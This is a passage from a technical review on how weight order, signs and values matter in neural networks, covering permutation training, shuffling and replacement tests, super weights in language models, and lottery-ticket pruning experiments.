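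A wide enough random network therefore almost certainly contains close copies of all the numbers in the evenly spaced network. Small changes in these numbers change the output only slightly, so the copies approximate the target nearly as well. The leftover weights cancel as before, because the gaps between random values also shrink as more values are drawn.

The theorem thus requires a large set of weights, spread over the right range and balanced between positive and negative, but their exact values matter little. Proofs that large random networks contain good subnetworks also rely on finding suitable numbers among many random ones. In those proofs, however, a mask can remove the remaining weights, while a permutation has to keep them.

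The comparison may also explain why LaPerm worked well when half of Conv4's starting weights were zero. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof would be easier if the starting weights were sparse, because the zeros could go to unneeded neurons.

### Regression experiments

Cai and colleagues tested networks of the same form. They used LaPerm to search for the order of the output weights and ordinary training to set the scale and shift. They trained each one-input network on 1,600 random points between −1 and 1 and measured its largest error on 400 evenly spaced test points. The targets were the sine curve −sin(2πx) and the cubic ½(5x³ − 3x). They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

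The error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2) as the networks became wider, so halving it took about four times as many breakpoints. Random values in exact pairs, as in the theorem, did better than evenly spaced ones. Unpaired random values also worked but needed a wider network for the same accuracy, which suggests that pairing helps but is not essential.

The theory offers a partial explanation for the rate. A step that uses neighbouring breakpoints is wrong only in an interval whose width is proportional to 1/n, so its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n and its root-mean-square error to n^(−1/2). But this estimate covers a single step and ignores the leftover weights, whereas the experiments measured the largest error on smooth curves, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. *Structure Preservation in Neural Networks* (Chen, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the theorem's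 three authors, still lists a general error bound in terms of width as an open problem.

This rate is slow compared with that of unrestricted networks. With free output weights, the same ramps can be combined to connect n points on the curve with straight lines. For a smooth function, the error is proportional to 1/n², so four times as many breakpoints reduce it by a factor of 16. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the fixed values and how much from LaPerm's search.

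More inputs made the task harder. For −sin(πxy), Cai and colleagues used ramps in eight fixed directions, along the two axes and the diagonals. The network approximated the function well, but its error fell more slowly than n^(−1/2). For a function of three variables, sin(3x) · cos(y) · sin(2z), the error fell roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes about 64 times the width. They ran that experiment only once because it required so much computation.

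Cai and colleagues suspect that the choice of eight directions caused the slowdown in two dimensions, and there is a good mathematical reason to agree. Suppose the ramps ran only along the x and y axes. The network would then compute a sum g(x) + h(y), and every such sum satisfies

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0

The function xy gives 1 instead of 0, so no such network can approximate it closely. Adding the diagonals leads to a longer equation of the same kind, which −sin(πxy) does not satisfy either. With these fixed directions, the error would stop falling at some point even if the output weights could take any value. The slower rate therefore isn't good evidence that permutation itself works badly with more inputs.

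### Starting values that failed

The choice of starting values also mattered. Cai and colleagues tried eight random schemes on the sine curve. Two of them, Glorot uniform and He normal, failed to converge when applied to both the breakpoints and the output weights. Both converged when they were used only for the output weights and the breakpoints were drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

They attribute the failure to breakpoints on the wrong scale for the inputs. This can happen with the Glorot formula, which gives values within ±√(6/641), or about ±0.097, for a layer with one input and 640 neurons. If all the breakpoints lie in that narrow range, the network's output is a straight line on each side of it, and no order of the output weights can make it fit a sine curve. Ordinary training could move the breakpoints apart, but in these experiments they were fixed.

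The type of activation also mattered. Chen reports that networks with leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of a negative total through instead of setting it to zero, also learned the sine curve. But their error fell only about as fast as n^(−1/4), and random values did better than evenly spaced ones.

### Which weights move during training

To see how the order develops, Cai and colleagues recorded which output weights changed places at each of the first 400 synchronisations of one run on the sine curve. They divide the run into four stages. The first three are the steep fall in the loss, the plateau and the renewed fall already described. In the fourth, the loss levels off for good and the number of moves also settles down.

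When the loss was falling slowly, the weights that changed places formed narrow ribbons on the plot, each covering a small range of values. Cai and colleagues suggest that outside these ranges the updates may have been too small to move a weight past its neighbour before the next synchronisation. They hope that tracking which weights move could help identify the ones that matter, for example when deciding which to remove. But a weight can stay in place because it is already where it should be, so the moves in one small network do not show which weights it could do without.

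### What remains unproved

The theorem covers functions of a single input, while even a small MNIST image has 784 inputs. Chen describes extending the theorem to higher dimensions as an unsolved problem and suggests using building blocks from the finite element method, a standard technique for solving equations in physics and engineering. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published proof for two or more inputs.

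The network in the theorem is also much simpler than the ones Qiu and Suda trained. It has one layer of fixed ramps, and only a single weight vector is rearranged. LaPerm rearranges the weights of every layer, so the inputs to later layers change during training. Cai and colleagues sketch an extension to deeper networks, in which two neurons with output weights of 1 and −1 pass a number through an extra layer unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. This would show that extra layers do no harm, but not that rearranging their weights helps. Chen lists the effect of depth as another open question.

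The theorem guarantees that a good order exists, but not that a practical method will find it. The proof shows how to construct one, but only if the target function is known, and training has only examples of that function. In the regression experiments, LaPerm found useful orders in networks with at most 1,280 breakpoints, far fewer than the proof's construction needs. Good orders are probably much more common than the proof requires, but no theorem yet establishes when LaPerm will find one.

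## Shuffling and replacing the weights of ordinarily trained networks

Unlike LaPerm, ordinary training changes both the order and the values of the weights. To separate their effects, researchers change either the order or the values in a trained network, keep the other fixed, and see whether the network still works.

A shuffling test moves a trained network's weights to new locations without changing their values. If accuracy collapses, the network depended on the original arrangement. A replacement test supplies new values but keeps some of the arrangement, such as the ranking of the weights or the pattern of their signs. That arrangement was sufficient, at least with the new values, if the network remains accurate.

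A network can fail both tests, just as a phone number stops working if its digits are either reordered or changed. A collapse after shuffling therefore doesn't show that the values are unimportant. Only a successful replacement can show that, and Conv4 failed a replacement test when Qiu and Suda synchronised it only once, after ordinary training. Neither test shows how training produced the arrangement.

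Shuffling also changes the weights by a large amount. If a list of weights has mean zero and standard deviation s, a random shuffle replaces each weight with a nearly independent draw from the same list. The typical change is then √2 · s, or about 1.4s, while setting every weight to zero would change them by only s. A fair test must therefore compare shuffling with other changes of similar size.

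### Shuffling partly trained weights

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained ResNet-20, an image network with 272,000 weights that reaches 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then removed the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their values at an early training step k, and repeated the cycle. With k = 500, a little over one pass through the data, a subnetwork with 16.8% of the weights could train to the full network's accuracy. Subnetworks reset to their untrained weights did worse, so the first 500 steps had changed the weights in a way that helped later training.

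Frankle and colleagues altered the weights from step 500 and then trained the subnetwork as usual, to test whether the altered weights were still a good starting point. This is a less demanding test than requiring the network to work immediately, because further training can repair some of the damage. They used sparse subnetworks because a bad starting point affects these more visibly.

| Change to the weights from step 500 | Standard deviation of the change | Accuracy after training |
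|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across the whole network | 0.144 | No better than from untrained weights |
| Shuffle within each layer | 0.143 | No better than from untrained weights |
| Shuffle within each filter | 0.092 | Slightly better than the layer shuffle |
| Shuffle within each filter, among weights of the same sign | 0.049 | Much better than the ordinary filter shuffle |
| Keep the signs, restore the initial magnitudes | 0.042 | No better than from untrained weights |
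| Keep the magnitudes, restore the initial signs | 0.033 | Clearly better than from untrained weights |

Shuffling whole layers erased the benefit of early training, including with weights from step 2,000. Frankle and colleagues also shuffled the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron separately, which did as much harm as shuffling the layer. This result is the most relevant to permutation training because the shuffle preserves each neuron's set of values. They list this shuffle separately from the filter shuffle, so by "filter" they probably mean the small grid of weights for one input channel rather than a neuron's whole weight vector.

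They then added random Gaussian noise instead of shuffling. The weights from step 500 tolerated noise of between half and one times the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights. Stronger noise reduced accuracy to the level reached from untrained weights. The weights from step 2,000 tolerated noise of one standard deviation and kept some of their advantage at two standard deviations.

Across all the alterations, a larger change usually meant lower accuracy. With 26.2% of the weights remaining, the correlation was −0.67 for step 500 and −0.73 for step 2,000, so the size of the change accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy. Much of the harm from shuffling may have come from changing the weights so much. Strong noise also changes the weights' ranking, so adding noise doesn't test the effect of their values alone either.

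Some results don't fit this explanation. Restoring the initial magnitudes changed the weights slightly less than shuffling those of the same sign within filters, yet it removed the whole benefit of early training. Both alterations keep every sign, but only the shuffle keeps the trained magnitudes, and it leaves them close to where they were. This suggests that 500 steps of training had put useful information into the magnitudes, and that some of it survives when they are shuffled within filters.

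### Shuffling finished networks

A trained network usually has to work without further training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shuffled the values within each of the 22 parameter arrays of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 7.8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. The arrays included the stored means and variances of the batch-normalisation layers, so shuffling only the weights might have done less damage. The experiment included no comparison with noise of the same size, so it confirms that the arrangement was necessary but provides little evidence about the values.

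A gentler shuffle exchanges only weights of similar value. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) divided the range of weights in each layer into bins and shuffled the weights within each bin. Wider bins let weights that differ more change places. The researchers compared this with adding Gaussian noise, in networks that recognised digits, letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing. Three of the four layers had only 1% of the possible connections, and training had rearranged these connections after every pass through the data.

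Accuracy dropped quickly under both treatments. Shuffling did slightly more harm than noise when the disturbances were small, but less when they were larger. The strength of the shuffle is the width of a bin as a fraction of the whole range of weights, while the strength of the noise is its standard deviation as a multiple of the weights' average magnitude. These scales are not comparable, so the results don't show that location matters more for small changes and value for large ones.

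Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and have an average magnitude of 0.2. At a strength of 0.1, shuffling mixes weights up to 0.2 apart, which changes a weight by roughly 0.08 if the weights are spread evenly within the bin. Noise of the same nominal strength has a standard deviation of 0.02. This could explain why shuffling did more harm at first. Unlike noise, shuffling can change the weights only by a limited amount, because it reuses the existing values.

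Sulyok and colleagues found a much sharper difference between small and large weights when they removed connections. Removing the smallest weights first barely reduced accuracy until about 80% were gone, while removing the largest first brought accuracy to its minimum within the first few per cent. If a network works nearly as well with its small weights set to zero, their exact values can't matter much.

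### Reordering columns without changing the spectrum

A network needs more than the right values and the right spectrum. Shuffling a trained matrix cannot show this, because it also destroys most of the structure in the spectrum, as *SETOL* reported. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, describe a reordering that can show it.

They permute the columns of the matrix that turns the last hidden layer's outputs into the network's final outputs. If W is the matrix and P the permutation, the new matrix is WP. Every output neuron keeps its values, and all of them reorder their weights in the same way. The table of dot products between their weight vectors also stays the same, because

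(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The new matrix therefore has the same entries, the same norm in every row and the same singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The network's other parameters do not change.

This is like relabelling the hidden neurons without moving their outgoing weights with them. Suppose two hidden neurons output 1.6 and 0.5, and two output neurons have the weight vectors (2, −1) and (1, 0). The output neurons' totals are 2.7 and 1.6, so the first class wins. Swapping the columns turns the weight vectors into (−1, 2) and (0, 1). The totals become −0.6 and 0.5, so the second class wins. The swap leaves the weight vectors' squared norms at 5 and 1 and their dot product at 2.

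Kumar and Najan permuted the weights of 24 tiny networks, each with four inputs, eight hidden neurons and three classes. They chose permutations that had an effect, and these changed the predicted class on a median of 87% of 10,000 random inputs. They also swapped a chosen pair of columns in each of 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy changed by at least half a percentage point in 49 of them. In eight others, no prediction on the test images changed.

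A permutation can be harmless if it exchanges neurons that are always off or that duplicate each other. The output for an input stays the same exactly when W(P − I)h = 0, where h is the list of hidden outputs and I is the identity matrix. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the choice of which two columns to swap hardly affected overall accuracy. Accuracy after a random swap had a correlation of 0.975 with accuracy after the chosen swap. But a random swap typically reproduced only 14% of the chosen swap's changed predictions, so the choice of columns largely determined which images were affected.

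The column permutation preserves more of the trained matrix than any of the shuffles above, including how its neurons relate to each other. It breaks only the match between each column and the hidden neuron that feeds it. Statistics of single layers, such as weight profiles and spectra, therefore cannot determine what a network does, because its function also depends on how its layers are matched to each other.

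### Keeping the signs and replacing the magnitudes

A weight's sign is the coarsest part of its value, but the signs in a weight vector also show which connections hold numbers from the upper end of the ranking and which hold numbers from the lower end. If half the weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05, choosing the signs is the same as choosing the order. A network that needs only the right signs would therefore be good evidence that arrangement matters.

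Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, replaced the starting weights of sparse subnetworks from four small networks, one for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Frankle and Carbin had found that such subnetworks train well from their original starting weights but poorly from new random ones. Zhou and colleagues drew new values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude. All three replacements did worse than the original weights when the signs were random, but worked well when each weight kept its original sign.

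They concluded that an optimiser can start from almost anywhere as long as the signs are right, but has difficulty moving weights across zero. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments contradicted the first part for a deeper network. Signs from step 500 were useless without the magnitudes from the same step. By step 2,000, the signs alone and the magnitudes alone were about equally useful, though neither worked as well as both together. Only 9% of the signs had changed between those steps, so a small share of them must have mattered a lot.

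#### Why a sign can be hard to change

*Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2024) analysed the difficulty of getting a weight to cross zero in a network with one hidden neuron. The network computes a · ReLU(wx) and has to learn ReLU(x). The weights a and w start with equal magnitudes, and training in very small steps keeps their magnitudes equal.

If w starts negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, where the correct output is zero. Training can shrink this response, but the positive inputs never change the weights. If w starts positive and a starts negative, the output has the wrong sign, so both weights shrink to zero together, where the gradients vanish. Training succeeds for only one of the four sign combinations, when both weights start positive.

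Extra inputs can prevent one of the failures. Suppose a is positive but the weight on the relevant input starts negative. The other inputs can still make the neuron respond when the relevant input is positive, and training can then push the weight across zero. Once the weight is positive, the extra inputs can be removed, but the neuron fails again if the weight is then reset to its initial negative value. A large network therefore has an advantage in finding signs that a sparse network might not find on its own.

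Gadhikar and Burkholz then compared two ways of making larger networks sparse. After each round of removal, one resets the surviving weights to values from early in training, while the other continues from the trained values and usually does better. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving the first method the mask and signs learned by the second made it perform as well, though it still reset the magnitudes. Those magnitudes came from a partly trained network and were not random, so they may also have contributed.

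They also flipped signs at random. When most of the weights were still present, both methods recovered fully on CIFAR-10 after 30% of the signs in each layer were flipped. Neither recovered fully on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories.

#### Learned signs with random magnitudes

A later experiment used random magnitudes and a much harder task. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, used three established methods to train ResNet50 on ImageNet while removing 90% of its weights. They kept the final mask from each method, gave the remaining weights new starting values and trained the sparse network again. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

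| Starting weights on the learned mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6 | 71.89 | 68.38 |
| Original method, for comparison | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |

The learned signs recovered the full accuracy of all three methods, while the learned magnitudes were hardly better than random ones. This is the strongest evidence here that the arrangement of weights matters more than their values, because the mask and signs specify only whether each connection is positive, negative or absent. But the magnitudes still had to be trained afterwards, so the result shows only that the learned magnitudes were unnecessary as a starting point, and the finished network may still depend on them.

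Timing may help reconcile this with the ResNet-20 results. Frankle and colleagues took signs from the first few passes through the data, while Gadhikar and colleagues took them from the end of training. Signs from the tenth pass gave accuracy 0.4 to 2 percentage points below the original methods, but by the 30th pass the signs worked as well as the final ones. Early in training, the magnitudes may contain useful information that the signs do not yet reflect.

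Gadhikar and colleagues also tried to make signs easier to change. Their method, Sign-In, writes every weight as the product of two trainable numbers and periodically rebalances them. On a random mask that removed 90% of ResNet50, more signs changed during training, and accuracy rose from 71.56% to 72.19%, still well below that of AC/DC. They also proved for the one-neuron network that no smooth rewriting of the weights can correct every bad combination of signs.

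### What low precision removes

If a network works with heavily rounded weights, their exact values can't matter much. The CIFAR-100 processor with weights of only +1 and −1 is an extreme case, although its training also adjusted the activation functions. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) notes that many compression methods can store the magnitudes of trained weights in less than one bit each on average. The signs then limit further compression, because each still takes a full bit.

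Rounding weights to low precision removes most of their order as well as their exact values, although low precision is often taken as evidence that location matters more than value. A sign and a compressed magnitude together take less than two bits per weight, far fewer than the complete order of a long weight vector would take, so most of the exact ranking must be lost. A network that still works after such compression needs only a rough version of its values and their order: which connections are strongly positive, strongly negative or near zero.

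Sakai and Ichikawa examined the signs of the weights in an image-processing network of fully connected layers, a convolutional network and a language model. In all three, the sign matrices had nearly the same spectra as matrices of signs chosen by coin flips. This makes them hard to compress, but random signs are just as hard to compress, so the difficulty does not show that the signs contain much learned information.

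Sakai and Ichikawa trained a language model from scratch and found that most weights kept the random sign they started with. The researchers attribute this to a narrow region around zero, which a weight must cross to change sign and which most weights rarely enter. If each return to that region has a probability of at most g, the chance of k or more lasting sign changes falls roughly as gᵏ⁻¹. In experiments with models from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, such changes were rarer in larger models.

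In the sparse ResNet50 networks of Gadhikar and colleagues, by contrast, about half of the signs changed, as would be expected if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones. The two studies used different kinds of network and training, and Sakai and Ichikawa predict more changes with small models, small batches and a constant learning rate, so neither figure is a general rule. Signs that stay the same contain no information about the task by themselves, but they matter to the finished network because training has fitted the magnitudes to them.

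### A few weights that must be large

Removing a single weight can make some language models fail, even though they still work after changes to most of their other weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that removing one such "super weight" can increase perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions to the level of guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

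Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified. The accuracies below are for a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
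| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights and found no effect, even though one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger extreme weights than OLMo-1B. A large value is therefore not enough to make a weight critical; the weight also has to be on the right connection. These models may still have super weights elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for unusually large signals inside the network, not by the size of the weights.

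Setting a large weight to zero moves it from the end of the ranking to the middle, so it changes the weight's rank as well as its value. Another experiment by Subramanian and colleagues came closer to changing only the values. They trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze all the others. With 100 trainable weights, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training changed these weights by 8% on average and by at most about 31%, so they would still have been among the largest in the model. In a single control run, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.18%. For these few large weights, keeping roughly the same rank was evidently not enough to preserve accuracy.

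Two repair experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether a super weight's exact value is essential. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), fine-tuning restored the super weight of Llama-2-7B to within 0.0001 of its original value. But a forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B, then training a small correction to its row of the matrix. The correction recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight, so other values could largely compensate for its loss.

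The exact values of other large weights matter less. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports that if a model's super weight is kept intact, capping its other extreme weights lets it tolerate much coarser rounding. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar concentration among neurons, where disabling three was enough to make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. But disabling a neuron removes everything it contributes, so that result is weak evidence about the values of individual weights.

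Super weights are a problem for the idea that training mostly rearranges the initial values. If a language model depends on a weight far larger than any of its initial weights, like the outliers in Pythia, a network trained by permutation would have to use many ordinary weights to get the same effect. The repaired OLMo-1B suggests that this may be possible, but its correction could use any values, not just rearranged initial ones.

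## Lottery tickets: sparse subnetworks that train well from their original weights

Researchers have known since the 1980s that they can prune (remove) many of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The remaining sparse networks were usually hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin found that some of them trained well if each remaining weight started again from its initial value.

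Their lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a dense network, which has all its connections, with random starting weights θ₀. Suppose that ordinary training brings this network to its lowest loss on held-out examples after j steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m for which the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀, trained with the mask fixed, gets there after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where

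j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a,  and m keeps far fewer weights than the dense network has.

Frankle and Carbin call a sparse subnetwork that trains well from its original weights a winning ticket. The ticket is only a starting point, because its weights still have to change value during training, whereas permutation training produces a finished network by only rearranging the initial weights.

### Finding a ticket by repeated pruning

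Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Train the dense network from its random weights.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
4. Train the subnetwork, then repeat from step 2.

A neuron might start with the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2) and end training with (0.05, −0.6, 0.4, −0.1). Removing the two trained weights with the smallest magnitudes gives the mask (0, 1, 1, 0), and resetting the other two to their original values gives (0, −0.5, 0.1, 0). The weight that started at 0.1 survives even though it was initially the smallest in magnitude, while the one that started at 0.3 is removed, so the mask depends on training as well as on the initial weights.

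After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so it takes 15 rounds, each with a full training run, to get down to 3.5%. Frankle and Carbin tried this on LeNet, a small fully connected network for MNIST, and on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The subnetworks were often more accurate than the full networks:

| Network | Weights | Largest gain in test accuracy | Weights left at that point |
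|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 0.3 points | 13.5% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

They measured these gains at the step where the loss on held-out images was lowest. The subnetworks also learned up to 3.5 times as fast in Conv-2 and Conv-4. LeNet's tickets did not fall back to the full network's accuracy until only 3.6% of the weights were left. Removing all the unwanted weights at once also produced tickets, but they had to be larger.

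### The same mask with new random values

Frankle and Carbin tested whether a sparse subnetwork trains well just because it has the right connections. They kept each ticket's mask and drew new random values for the surviving weights, three times per ticket. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the tickets with their original values reached their lowest held-out loss 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn networks and were half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the full network's accuracy at about this size, whereas the tickets did so only when 2.9% of the weights were left.

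The connections contributed something on their own. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, moderately sparse networks with new initial weights matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy.

The surviving weights moved further during training than the others did, so the tickets were not nearly trained from the outset. The starting values of these weights must have made the network easier to train, and the sign experiments of Zhou and colleagues suggest that in networks this small the signs mattered most.

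### Larger networks

The original values lost their advantage in larger networks with standard training settings. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared four versions of each network. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and images | Full network | Mask with original values | Same mask, new values | Random mask |
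|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Only LeNet's subnetwork came close to the full network. In ResNet-20, a random mask did as well as the one from iterative pruning.

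Frankle and Carbin had already seen this problem in a ResNet and in VGG-19 at the usual learning rate of 0.1. A rate of 0.01 restored the advantage of the original values but made the full networks less accurate. Raising the rate gradually from zero also helped, but they found no setting that produced tickets from the ResNet at 0.1.

These failures do not disprove the hypothesis, which requires only that a good mask exists. Iterative magnitude pruning is one way to look for such a mask and may have missed one. But support for the hypothesis had come from the method's successes, so the failures left it without evidence in the networks people were more likely to use.

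### Rewinding to an early point in training

Frankle and colleagues fixed the method by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from an early training step instead of their random starting values. This procedure produced the ResNet-20 subnetworks in the shuffling experiments. ResNet-20 needed rewinding to step 500, which is less than 1% of the way through its full training run.

They linked this to the randomness in SGD. In their test, they trained two copies of a network from identical weights but gave them the training images in different random orders, with different random alterations. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture. The instability of the network is

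max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ · (E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where α runs from 0 to 1. If this is below two percentage points, they call the network stable. The two copies have then ended up in the same low-error region, with no barrier on the straight line between them.

From random starting weights, only LeNet was stable. In the other networks, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing. All of them became stable later in training, and the sparse subnetworks usually did so sooner than the full networks:

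| Network | Full network stable from | Sparse subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | step 500 |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | pass 18 of 90 | pass 5 |
| Inception-v3 | pass 28 of about 170 | pass 6 |

The subnetworks became stable and began to match the full network's accuracy from roughly the same starting points. Except in LeNet, subnetworks with random masks or redrawn weights never became stable or matched that accuracy. The gentler learning rates that had allowed Frankle and Carbin's tickets to train well also made them stable.

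This is a correlation, and it holds only for some subnetwork sizes. In ResNet-20, the two points coincided when 13% to 51% of the weights remained. Larger subnetworks have so much spare capacity that they may do well wherever training takes them.

The need for rewinding weakens the idea that the initial random weights already contain a winning ticket. If the same starting weights can lead to quite different solutions depending on the order of the images, a mask made for one solution may not suit another. By step 500, training has narrowed the range of possible solutions, but it has also changed the weights. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" because their weights no longer come straight from a random draw.

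The masks also vary between training runs. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes training a network several times from the same starting weights, with the images in a different order each time. In both a five-layer network and ResNet-20, magnitude pruning removed some weights in only some of the runs. The starting weights still have some influence on the mask, because a weight that starts very small is likely to stay small.

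### What the mask passes back

Iterative magnitude pruning chooses its mask at the end of training and applies it near the beginning, so the mask gives the early network information about a solution that training has not yet reached. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen et al., 2022) investigates what that information is.

In a space with one axis for every weight, a mask confines training to the axes of the weights it keeps. Paul and colleagues compared the trained subnetworks from successive rounds of pruning, using the same straight-line test as before. At higher sparsities, there was no barrier between them as long as both matched the full network's accuracy, but one appeared when pruning began to reduce accuracy. They conclude that a good mask picks out a smaller space that still passes through the low-error region found in the previous round. Training can return to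 that region even though removing weights has shifted its starting point.

This also explains why pruning works better in small steps. Setting weights to zero moves a trained network away from its solution, and removing more weights moves it further. If the error rises steeply around the solution, no network that uses only the weights left after a large cut performs well. After a small cut, retraining produces a new set of small weights, which the next round can remove with little increase in error. Continuing to train at a low learning rate does not produce these small weights, which Paul and colleagues suggest is why that variant of the method fails.

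A ticket may thus mostly relearn a solution that the full network has already found. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet20 ticket five times on CIFAR-10 with different data orders. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on an average of 3.5% of the test images, compared with 9.3% for networks pruned from separate training runs. The researchers also found that the ticket's solution lay in the same low-error region as the dense network's, after they corrected for the way averaging weights shrinks the variation in neurons' outputs. Paul and colleagues, who did not make this correction, had found barriers between some dense and sparse solutions.

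In most networks, it is hard to tell what a particular set of connections does. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) uses networks small enough to show which features each neuron represents. In these networks, a ticket preserves places where the starting weights are already close to the patterns that training will form. The ticket therefore includes the initial values as well as the mask. It is unclear how far this applies to larger networks, where the initial values were not enough.

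### Shuffling the mask

Moving a mask's zeros and ones to random places does not lower accuracy if the mask was chosen before training, which suggests that their exact locations don't matter. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four methods for choosing such masks. One keeps the largest starting weights. The others, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, use gradients to estimate which weights the network will need.

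Shuffling each mask within its layers left accuracy unchanged or even improved it, as did drawing new starting values. With GraSP, keeping the weights it ranked least useful worked just as well as keeping those it ranked most useful. These methods are useful only for setting how many weights to remove from each layer, because choosing which ones to remove at random within the layer works equally well.

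The simplest of the four methods shows how this can happen. Under the He normal scheme, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.27 in a layer with 27 inputs per filter and 0.059 in a layer with 576. Removing every weight below 0.05 in absolute value therefore removes about 15% of the first layer and 60% of the second. Within each layer, the choice of weights depends only on their random starting values, not on the images. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same starting variance, the method did no better than removing weights at random.

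Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a related explanation for all four methods. They found that shuffling the mask or redrawing the values barely changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer.

Masks chosen after training, by contrast, get worse when shuffled. Frankle and colleagues could remove 73.8% of ResNet-20's weights without losing accuracy by cutting the smallest trained weights, but only 49% when they shuffled the mask within layers. SNIP also produced better masks when they applied it later in training, and shuffling those masks did more damage.

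The values that the surviving weights return to also matter. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested lottery tickets whose masks came from a trained network but whose weights were reset to their random starting values. Shuffling these masks within layers did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy also did not fall when they chose the mask using a network trained on scrambled images and random labels, then trained the tickets on the real data.

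Su and colleagues then built "random tickets" by using a simple formula to set how many weights to keep in each layer and randomly choosing which ones. They compared these with subnetworks that kept their trained weights and were retrained with the full learning-rate schedule. The results below are for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, where the full network reached 94.62% accuracy.

| Subnetwork | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
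|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket with its random starting values | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random ticket | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Trained weights kept | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
| Trained weights kept, but shuffled within layers | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |

The last shuffle kept the mask fixed and moved the surviving weights among the remaining connections. This removed the whole advantage of the trained weights, which fits the earlier evidence that trained values are useful mainly in their original positions.

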